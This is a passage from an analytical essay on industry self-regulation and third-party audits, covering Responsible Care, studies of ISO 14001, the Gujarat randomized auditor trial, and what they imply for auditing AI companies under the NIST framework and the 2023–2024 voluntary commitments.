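These may well be real improvements, but the association does not compare its members with other chemical companies. All the figures also start more than a decade after certification became compulsory, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced.

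Andrew King, who had judged the early programme inadequate, later viewed it more favourably. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and writes that newer research seems to suggest a positive effect. On pollution, he cites the 2005 study of ISO 14001, which found that Responsible Care members were more likely to have environmental management systems. That study was published the year certification became compulsory, too early to measure the effects of certification.

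### Does certification do nothing?

The accident figures are too imprecise to establish that certification made no difference, though that is the simplest reading of the two later studies. Li and colleagues' 2014 draft had only 150 accidents over 16 years, and members' facilities had 0.81 accidents per 100 facilities a year. Relative to that rate, the interval in the table runs from a cut of more than half to a rise of more than three-quarters, so the results are consistent with certification having prevented half of all accidents at members' facilities.

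The emissions study had more data, because plants report emissions every year whereas accidents are rare. Even so, its estimates may have been fairly rough. In a preliminary draft from December 2013, which used a different sample of 935 plants, Vidovic and colleagues estimated that certification raised emissions by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% fall to a 26% rise. These are not the published figures, but they indicate how precise estimates from such data can be. A study this imprecise could easily miss a 10% reduction, which would be well worth having.

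The way the researchers defined certification may also have hidden part of its effect. Li and colleagues' draft counts every member's plant as certified from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. Auditors visited only a sample of plants, so many of those counted as certified may never have been audited. Some companies may also have begun to prepare when the association approved the requirement in June 2002, so part of any improvement would fall in the "before" period. Members already had peer reviews by then, so the studies measure what certification added to those reviews.

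Changes in membership also complicate the comparison. The association refused to give the researchers its membership records, so they had no data for 2002 to 2004, when companies were deciding whether to accept the new requirement. In their drafts, both teams assumed that a company listed in 2001 and again in 2005 had been a member throughout. They also left out plants that moved between member and non-member owners, and Li and colleagues dropped companies that had left by 2005 from their later data. These choices make the comparison cleaner among the companies that stayed. But careless companies may have quit to avoid an audit, leaving those with the least to change. The studies could not detect this kind of sorting, which the first section describes.

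Alternatively, the auditors may have done their work properly, and emissions may have stayed the same because the audits covered management systems and each company chose its own pollution targets. In that case, the finding would be little evidence about the effect of a standard that limited emissions and had auditors measure them.

Weak penalties could have had the same effect. Both teams wrote in 2013 and 2014 that the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code. But their evidence comes mainly from before certification, and King mentions a later disciplinary system. It is therefore unclear what penalty a company would have faced for failing an audit after 2005. If the penalty was light, a careless company had no strong reason to change.

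Together, the studies give no good evidence that certification improved conduct, but they leave room for a moderate benefit. They also weaken Berliner and Prakash's explanation that the UN Global Compact had poor results because it lacked monitoring and penalties. Responsible Care added monitoring, and no clear improvement followed. Penalties may still be what was missing, but this case cannot prove it because the association never introduced them separately from the audits. The results also come only from the United States. In many other countries, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian book, companies can belong to the national chemical association without joining Responsible Care.

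King and Lenox cite the American nuclear power industry as having a programme with stronger backing. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to oversee its own safety, and the institute could pass its findings to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. A nuclear operator that ignored the institute could therefore lose permission to run its reactor, a heavier penalty than the loss of trade association membership that a chemical company risked by ignoring Responsible Care. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Penalties alone do not explain that success, because the institute also had other advantages, including fewer companies to oversee and less competition among them.

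## ISO 14001: does certified environmental management cut pollution?

ISO 14001, the environmental standard behind the Responsible Care certificates, is one of the most closely studied certifiable standards. It has the same general structure as ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI. Most of the larger American studies found that certified plants improved more than others, but it is less clear how much of the difference was due to certification.

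### What a certified plant has to do

ISO published ISO 14001 in 1996. To get a certificate, a plant must run an environmental management system. The plant must review how its work affects the environment, set objectives, plan how to meet them, put named people in charge, train staff, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A plant can do all this without a certificate, and can even declare for itself that it meets the standard, but the certificate adds an outside audit.

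ISO 14001 sets no emission limits. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) points out that a plant also doesn't have to show that it breaks environmental law less often. It has to commit to obeying the law, and a working management system counts as evidence of that commitment. A growing plant could therefore release more pollution every year without its auditors finding anything wrong.

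Certification is still expensive. Around 2000, setting up a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and an American official put the average for large facilities at about $1 million. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, who all called the paperwork substantial. One plant flew an ISO 14001 flag. Another got a favourable story in the local newspaper, although its earlier award for preventing pollution had been covered more prominently.

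The standard has spread despite these costs. About 36,000 facilities held certificates in 2001, and ISO's annual survey counted roughly 530,000 valid certificates in 2022.

### Studies that found improvement

Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified plants complied with the law more often. They studied 3,709 American plants that count as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance. Regulators usually list a plant only after a warning and several further steps, so the measure leaves out trivial lapses.

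In simplified form, they estimated

*share of time in breach = β × certified + γ × record in 1995–96 + other controls + correction for the decision to join.*

The estimate of β was −0.077, meaning 7.7 percentage points less time in breach. Potoski and Prakash describe this as about 25 days a year. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the standard error, is about 4 to 52 days.

Much of this effect comes from the correction, the last term in the equation. On average, certified plants spent 11.4% of the time in breach and uncertified plants 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The correction raises the estimate because, according to the model, the plants that joined had hidden problems and would otherwise have done worse than the rest. To estimate the correction, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a plant's emissions in 1995–96 affected its later record only by influencing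 whether it joined. This is debatable, since a heavy polluter may have more equipment that could put it in breach. They report that the result did not depend on this assumption, but without it the correction depends on assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

A plant could also spend less time in breach without polluting less, for example by keeping better records. Plants could be listed as in breach for failing to meet the procedural requirements of their permits, and most American air rules govern control equipment and reporting rather than the total quantity a plant may emit.

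*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), by the same two researchers, examined emissions from more than 3,000 plants regulated under the same law. Certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for each plant's past emissions, legal record and decision to join.

Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, compared certified and uncertified facilities in a sample of thousands of American manufacturers. He found that ISO 14001 attracted companies that already performed better, and that they improved further after adopting it. But the size and statistical significance of the improvement varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance, so the study supports a benefit but doesn't establish how large it is.

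In *Explaining the impact of ISO 14001 on emission performance*, Russo (2009) studied toxic emissions from a large sample of electronics plants. According to a review by Vidovic and colleagues, Russo found that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell the longer a plant was certified.

Some even earlier studies reported large benefits but deserve little weight. One collected data only from certified plants. Two others relied on surveys for data on both plants' practices and their results, and the respondents had probably made the decision about whether to seek certification.

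### Separating the system from the certificate

In the 2005 study of American factories described earlier, King and colleagues instead asked whether a certificate had any effect beyond that of the management system behind it. The two are easy to confuse because every certified plant is supposed to have a system, but many uncertified plants have one too. Of the 7,899 plants in the sample, 3,300 showed signs of a system before 1995, when ISO had not yet published the standard, and only 7% of the sample ever obtained a certificate.

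King and colleagues used reports to the Toxic Release Inventory to identify which plants had an environmental management system. In these reports, plants had to say where they got the idea for any change in production that reduced waste. The researchers counted a plant as having a working system if the source was, for example, an internal pollution audit or a formal scheme for employees' suggestions. They measured performance by King and Lenox's method, which gives higher scores to plants that generate less waste than expected.

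Certified plants were more likely to have a working system, so a certificate was some evidence of one. Plants with a system also improved more in the following year, by 0.08 on a scale where 1 is roughly the typical spread between plants in a sector. Certification was associated with an estimated additional improvement of 0.06, but King and colleagues did not count this as statistically significant.

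That second result is weaker evidence of no effect than its reputation suggests. King and colleagues accepted results only at the 1% level because their sample was so large. The standard error was 0.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00 to 0.12, so the estimate is borderline at the usual 5% level. They also warned against treating it as evidence that certification does nothing, since most of the certificates were too recent for an effect to show.

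The result for management systems may also overstate their benefit. A plant that had a system but made no changes in production would not have been counted as having one. The plants counted had therefore largely made a change meant to reduce waste already, so they would be expected to generate less of it a year later. King and colleagues expected the error to understate the benefit instead, because plants with good systems that the data missed ended up in the comparison group.

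### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In an invented example of 100 plants, ten build a management system and get certified, and their waste falls by 8%. Another ten build the same system without seeking a certificate, and their waste also falls by 8%. The remaining eighty do nothing, and their waste stays the same.

| Comparison | Fall at certified plants | Fall at the others | Apparent effect |
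|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants and all other plants | 8% | 0.9% | 7.1 points |
| Certified plants and uncertified plants with the same system | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Potoski and Prakash made the first kind of comparison, and King and colleagues made something close to the second. Both can be correct. Certification accounts for the whole 8% if the ten certified plants would never have built a system without the prospect of a certificate, and for none of it if they already had the system and merely paid someone to confirm it. This is why King and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash.

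Unless a study separates them, the uncertified group also mixes plants that have an environmental management system with plants that have none. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* notes that the vast majority of facilities that adopt such a system, or parts of one, never get outside certification. Comparing certified plants with a group that includes many of these facilities will understate what a system achieves.

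The studies disagree even about which plants apply. Toffel found that cleaner companies did. In King and colleagues' data, certified plants performed worse than others in their sector, by 0.18 on the same scale. Potoski and Prakash found that plants with middling legal records were the most likely to join. Plants in breach about half the time had a predicted chance of 1.8%, compared with about 1% for those always or never in breach. The answer may depend on the industry. A preliminary project report published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that companies frequently use ISO 14001 to improve their performance rather than to show that it is already excellent, and that this is likely to vary by industry.

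The selection effect could bias a simple comparison in either direction. In Spain, it exaggerated the financial benefit of certification. *Cause of Effect?* (Dick, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Tarí, 2008) found that certified firms were financially ahead of others, but that their lead had been larger before certification.

The length of time plants had been certified may explain some of the rest. King and colleagues' data ended in 2001, when few plants had held a certificate for more than a few years, and Russo's results suggest that the benefits build up gradually. But plants that did not benefit from the standard may have let their certificates lapse, which would leave the more committed plants as the long-standing holders.

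Certification probably brought a modest improvement where it led a plant to build a management system, and little where the plant already had one. This would also fit the disappointing results of certification under Responsible Care, whose members were already more likely than other companies to have management systems. Toffel, however, contrasted ISO 14001 with earlier voluntary programmes that had no outside verification and had failed, and suggested that verification may be necessary. It may be, but the later experience of Responsible Care indicates that it isn't sufficient. The two schemes also recruit differently, since plants choose to apply for ISO 14001, whereas chemical companies had to accept audits to stay in their trade association.

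### Certificates for show

Companies differ widely in what they do with the standard, and averages across thousands of plants don't show these differences. For *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral interviewed people who worked at nine certified plants in Canada. He concluded that much of the activity around the standard was ceremonial. Plants kept up the documents to show that they conformed, but the documents were only loosely connected to daily work. Boiral called the standard a "rational myth", meaning that companies adopt it because it looks like sound management, whether or not it improves anything.

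Nine plants are too few to show how common this is, but interviews can reveal things that aren't in emissions data. A researcher working from a list of certificates would have counted all nine plants as adopters.

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann compared certified facilities that used the standard's practices in their daily work with those that applied them poorly, and found better environmental performance among the first group. This helps explain the weak and uneven averages in other studies, because a sample with many poor implementers will show little benefit even if the standard works well for the rest. The comparison does not fully settle what caused the difference, because a manager who takes the standard seriously probably takes pollution seriously too, and might have reduced it without the standard.

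A plant that implements the standard poorly should in principle lose its certificate. The managers and regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed repeatedly said that outside audits helped to prevent deliberate shirking. Potoski and Prakash nevertheless found no apparent way to punish members that fell short, apart from the yearly audits, and the client chooses and pays the auditor.

### When companies do the work

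Delmas and Toffel (2008) observe that customers' demand for certificates tends to reach a company through its marketing department. That department can use a certificate even if the plant's engineers never consult the environmental management manual.

King and colleagues found that supplying car assemblers strongly raised a plant's chance of getting certified. Before 1995, however, these suppliers were no more likely than other plants to have a working environmental management system. Carmakers had not yet begun asking for certificates then, so the finding leaves open whether suppliers later built real systems in order to qualify.

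For *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Christmann and Taylor surveyed certified firms in China, although the standard was ISO 9000, which covers quality management, rather than ISO 14001. Firms chose how thoroughly to implement it based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected for falling short. A buyer that asks for a certificate and never follows up is therefore likely to get a certified supplier that hasn't implemented the standard thoroughly. If the same is true of environmental standards, the outside audit works best as a supplement to the buyer's own checks.

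In King and colleagues' data, plants in states with stricter environmental regulation were more likely to have a working management system, but no more likely to seek a certificate for it. One explanation is that inspectors can see for themselves whether a plant is well run, so the plant doesn't need a certificate to convince them.

Potoski and Prakash found that inspections encouraged certification, though the effect was small. The predicted chance of certification rose from 1.9% for a plant with few inspections to 2.6% for one with many. The education of nearby residents made more difference. The chance was 1.6% where relatively few had finished high school and 3.0% where many had, perhaps because more educated residents expect more of a plant or are more likely to know what the certificate means.

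They also asked whether such a scheme should admit only companies with clean records. The estimated benefit was 6.5 percentage points among plants with perfect records and 7.7 for the whole sample, which they took to mean that the standard helps most where there is more to fix. That is plausible, but the gap between the two figures is much smaller than the uncertainty in the main estimate, so it is weak evidence for admitting companies without clean records.

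Some of the better evidence that management duties can reduce pollution comes from laws rather than certification. In the 1990s, 14 American states required plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how to prevent pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared plants under these laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 in total. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut waste at its source. Legislatures decided which plants had to plan, so the keenness of individual managers cannot explain the result, although the states that passed these laws may have differed from others in ways that also reduced pollution.

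### Evidence from other countries and later years

A Swedish study found a much smaller effect than the American ones. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016) followed 66 manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. Unlike most other studies, it took account of how fast firms had been improving before they adopted the standard. Certified and uncertified firms showed no significant difference in any of six environmental areas. There were hints that certified firms did better on energy use and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions. The study offers no support for a large effect, though with 116 firms it could easily have missed a moderate one.

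More recent evidence is more favourable. Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi studied 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found that adopting ISO 14001 reduced the intensity of their carbon emissions and raised their profits. Intensity is emissions relative to the size of the business, so a growing company can reduce it while emitting more in total. These large, listed companies may also have adopted the standard as part of a wider climate programme that would have cut emissions anyway.

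Arocena and colleagues found that the effect on carbon was stronger in countries where the public was less concerned about the environment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies implement the standard properly only under outside pressure. Perhaps companies in countries with a more demanding public had already made the easy cuts, so the standard had less effect there. The findings make a real benefit somewhat more likely, but they do not overturn earlier evidence of modest and uneven gains.

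It is also uncertain how far the American results apply where most certificates are now. China had more than 100,000 ISO 14001 certificates in 2013, the most of any country, while the United States ranked ninth (Nemati and Zheng, 2019). Potoski and Prakash studied plants that faced inspectors who could fine them, and expressly did not claim that the standard would still work if the law behind it were weaker.

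## The Gujarat experiment: changing who picks and pays the auditor

A plant that wants an ISO 14001 certificate chooses its auditor and pays the fee. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different arrangement on 473 industrial plants. They gave about half of the plants an auditor picked at random and paid from a common fund. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The plants in the new system were also chosen at random, so the selection effects that complicate studies of ISO 14001 are unlikely to explain the difference.

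### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat produced 19% of India's registered manufacturing output and had three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court, responding to the perceived failure of government inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

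The court did try to prevent conflicts of interest. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could also decertify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report.

These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) states that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers the reports were unreliable. The board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to have the requirement scrapped, arguing that the board did not follow up.

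The prices were evidence of the same problem. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average. At a textile plant, the most common type, three visits with proper sampling and laboratory tests cost about 40,000. Auditors who did all the work at the usual price would have lost money, so many presumably skipped measurements and made up the figures.

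### The auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor suspects that a plant is over the legal limit. The auditor can measure and report the true figure, or shade the report by writing in a lower one. Shading pays when

*future fees kept + measurement costs saved > chance of being caught × cost of being caught.*

The future fees are the profits from keeping a client that would otherwise switch to a more lenient auditor. The main penalty for being caught is losing the certification and therefore all future work.

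In an invented example, an auditor has five clients, each worth 60,000 rupees in future profit. Making up the readings saves 20,000 rupees per audit. Losing the certification would cost the auditor all five clients, or 300,000 rupees. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, a plant can't drop its auditor over an unfavorable report, so the 60,000 rupees no longer depend on what the auditor reports. The table assumes the certification is worth the same under every arrangement.

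| Arrangement | Gain from shading | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses auditor, few checks | 80,000 | 2% | 6,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment, few checks | 20,000 | 2% | 6,000 | Yes |
| Plant chooses auditor, frequent checks | 80,000 | 20% | 60,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment, frequent checks | 20,000 | 20% | 60,000 | No |

With these numbers, neither change is enough alone, though a 30% chance of being caught would make shading unprofitable even if plants still chose their auditors. A plant can also offer the auditor a bribe. It would have to pay more than 40,000 rupees under the last arrangement, but nothing extra under the first, because the prospect of future fees is enough to persuade the auditor.

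Higher audit fees make the certification more valuable and therefore more costly to lose. But if nobody checks the reports, auditors can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client, and carry on as before.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered the eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

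- A random draw determined which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

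To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

*(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings*

and averaged the results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's figures matched the repeat readings on average. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

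Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at plants in both groups.

### What changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases. In the repeat readings, 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing in a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

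Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, when the true share was about 56%, so roughly 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, that figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The same audit firms were more honest when their terms of work changed, so the new system attracting better auditors does not explain the result. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

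Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the standard error, is about 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think these readings were genuine. Pollution probably fell, but it is unclear by how much.

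Nearly all the reduction was among the dirtiest fifth or so, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

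### What the trial leaves open

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay started a year after the rest, which gives some evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old system. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the random assignment of plants. Accuracy pay was also not the only cause of the higher readings, because auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

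The audit requirement applied to both groups, so the trial compared two kinds of audit and doesn't measure how much any audit achieves compared with none.

The board's power to punish was probably essential. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at least once to about one in ten of the plants. The American chemical association behind Responsible Care had apparently never expelled a member for breaking its code, so an honest auditor might have changed little there.

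The Gujarat auditors compared pollution with legal limits, whereas an ISO 14001 auditor checks a management system. Giving ISO 14001 auditors the same incentives might therefore produce more accurate reports about those systems without reducing emissions.

### Other remedies for audit capture

False reporting was widespread under Gujarat's old system even though it already included auditor rotation and the threat of decertification. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients, but the companies still chose and paid their auditors. The act did not require rotation, which three former heads of the country's financial regulator had argued for.

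The choice of auditor seems to matter even without the rest of the Gujarat package. In 2011, as part of an austerity package, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint their towns' auditors and began assigning them at random. The rest of the austerity package took effect immediately, but each town switched only when its auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the towns that switched improved their budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly by raising more in taxes. The effect was larger where the risk of capture had been highest and where auditors had more expertise.

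On the effect of who pays, Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Gujarat adopted much of the new system statewide in January 2015. According to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the trial, the scheme included random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. J-PAL adds that software makes the assignments, so neither the board nor the auditors can influence them.

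There seems to be no study of whether the statewide scheme reduced pollution, and an official review was discouraging. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, examined 26 of the scheme's audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its review, notes mismatches between the reports' air readings and data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Pollution varies from day to day, so a mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied. The sample also included power stations and refineries, which the trial did not. But the board had not asked auditors about data missing from their reports, and the public could not see the reports.

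The blogger gulzar05 predicted this kind of trouble in *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017). He argued that having one set of auditors check another takes too much effort for weak public bodies to do on a large scale. The staffing figures support him, since the state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, leaving 505. He also objected that the trial taught officials little, because outside audits would obviously reduce pollution. This is less convincing, as Gujarat had required outside audits for more than a decade and many of the reports were false.

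India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, adopt only part of the Gujarat design. Govindarajan, in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, describes random assignment and penalties for auditors who falsify data. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends pooled fees, compulsory random assignment, rotation, repeat audits by regulators, and civil and criminal liability for deliberate misreporting. It also recommends publishing the findings, which would let local people compare a report with what they see coming out of the plant.

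### Measuring a safety process twice

In Gujarat, a second team could take another sample from the same chimney. Some claims about AI can be rechecked in much the same way. If an auditor confirms that a model refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, a second team can repeat the test with new requests of the same kind. The company would have to keep an exact copy of the model, because a later version might behave differently.

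A safety process is harder to check a second time. Suppose a company says it investigates every serious incident within a week, and its auditor finds no exceptions. A second auditor could draw a fresh sample from the original records and interview the staff involved. If 8 of 40 investigations turned out to be late, the first audit would look careless or dishonest. But if staff had backdated the records, both auditors might be fooled.

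A planted test could catch some of these cases. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever relies on a monitor makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them. They considered repeat readings a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. At an AI company, a few senior managers could let an accreditation body enter a realistic but invented incident into the reporting system. If staff ignored it and the auditor later reported that every incident had been investigated, the test would expose both failures.

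Judgments are the hardest thing to check, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's assessment of a dangerous capability was thorough enough. Paying them to agree would reward them for guessing each other's opinion, and would probably favour the conventional answer. Paying auditors for accuracy is therefore better suited to facts that a second visit can settle, such as whether a test took place before release.

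Random assignment and pooled fees don't depend on measurement, so they could apply to any audit. They would remove the hold an AI company has over an auditor it hires itself. But in the invented example, an auditor assigned at random still gained by skipping the work when few people checked it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would probably suit audits of AI companies too, since an auditor might need months to understand how a company trains and tests its models. A single fixed term of several years would give the auditor that time without making it worry about renewal.

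## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the NIST framework

Better incentives for auditors only help where there is an audit, and most safety promises AI developers have made since 2023 do not require one. The NIST framework, the American government's guidance on AI risk, is voluntary, like ISO 26000. So were two sets of public commitments that leading companies signed in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since checked how well the companies kept these commitments, and California has made one of the main promises compulsory for the largest developers.

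### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice into four functions, which a company is meant to repeat throughout the life of an AI system. A company building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines might apply them like this:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for the chatbot's risks and who can stop its release.
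- Map: work out who will use it and what could go wrong, for example when a parent asks about a child's dose.
- Measure: test how often the answers are wrong or dangerous.
- Manage: decide which faults to fix first, whether to release the chatbot and how to respond to problems afterwards.

The NIST framework describes good results in general terms and leaves the methods to the company, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). The company also decides how many wrong doses would be too many. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile covers twelve areas of risk, such as false statements made with confidence, and suggests more than 200 actions under the framework's four functions.

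NIST doesn't certify companies against its framework. A consultant can assess a company against it and write a favourable letter, but the letter has no official standing. Companies also don't have to sign up to use the framework, so it is hard to know how many AI developers do. Dhiman calls it widely adopted but doesn't give a count.

American agencies and procurement officials increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, so a company that wants government business has a reason to follow it. ISO 26000 lacks this advantage because its terms rule out its use in regulation and contracts. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order that had encouraged use of the NIST framework, but the guidance stayed in place, and NIST is now revising it.

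### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous capabilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
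3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
7. research the risks AI poses to society
8. use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so a company that never trained a stronger model had arguably promised nothing about the models it already sold.

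The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the checking themselves for all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company received one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it was doing what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Its score was

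*indicators met ÷ 30.*

OpenAI met 25 indicators, for a score of 83%. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. With that much initial disagreement, a gap of a few percentage points between two companies means little.

The larger gaps between scores are more informative. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while the average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

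The table shows how unevenly the companies kept different parts of their promises.

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It reports which uses its model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It tests for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
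| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Among whole commitments, the companies did best at labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because companies with no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

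The 16 companies did worst at protecting model weights, earning 8 of a possible 48 points (17%), and 11 of them earned none. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights well without saying so, since publishing details of a security system can help a thief. Others mostly did not develop models and had little to protect. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and half the companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because such rewards only work if outsiders know about them.

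The scores therefore measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

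The study also has no scores from before the companies signed, so it cannot show how many of OpenAI's practices, for example, resulted from its commitment.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to:

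- set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model would be intolerable
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if it cannot do so
- publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

Companies could change their approach later, but they promised to give their reasons publicly. This part of the Seoul commitments is much less vague than the White House list because publication is easy to check and had a deadline.

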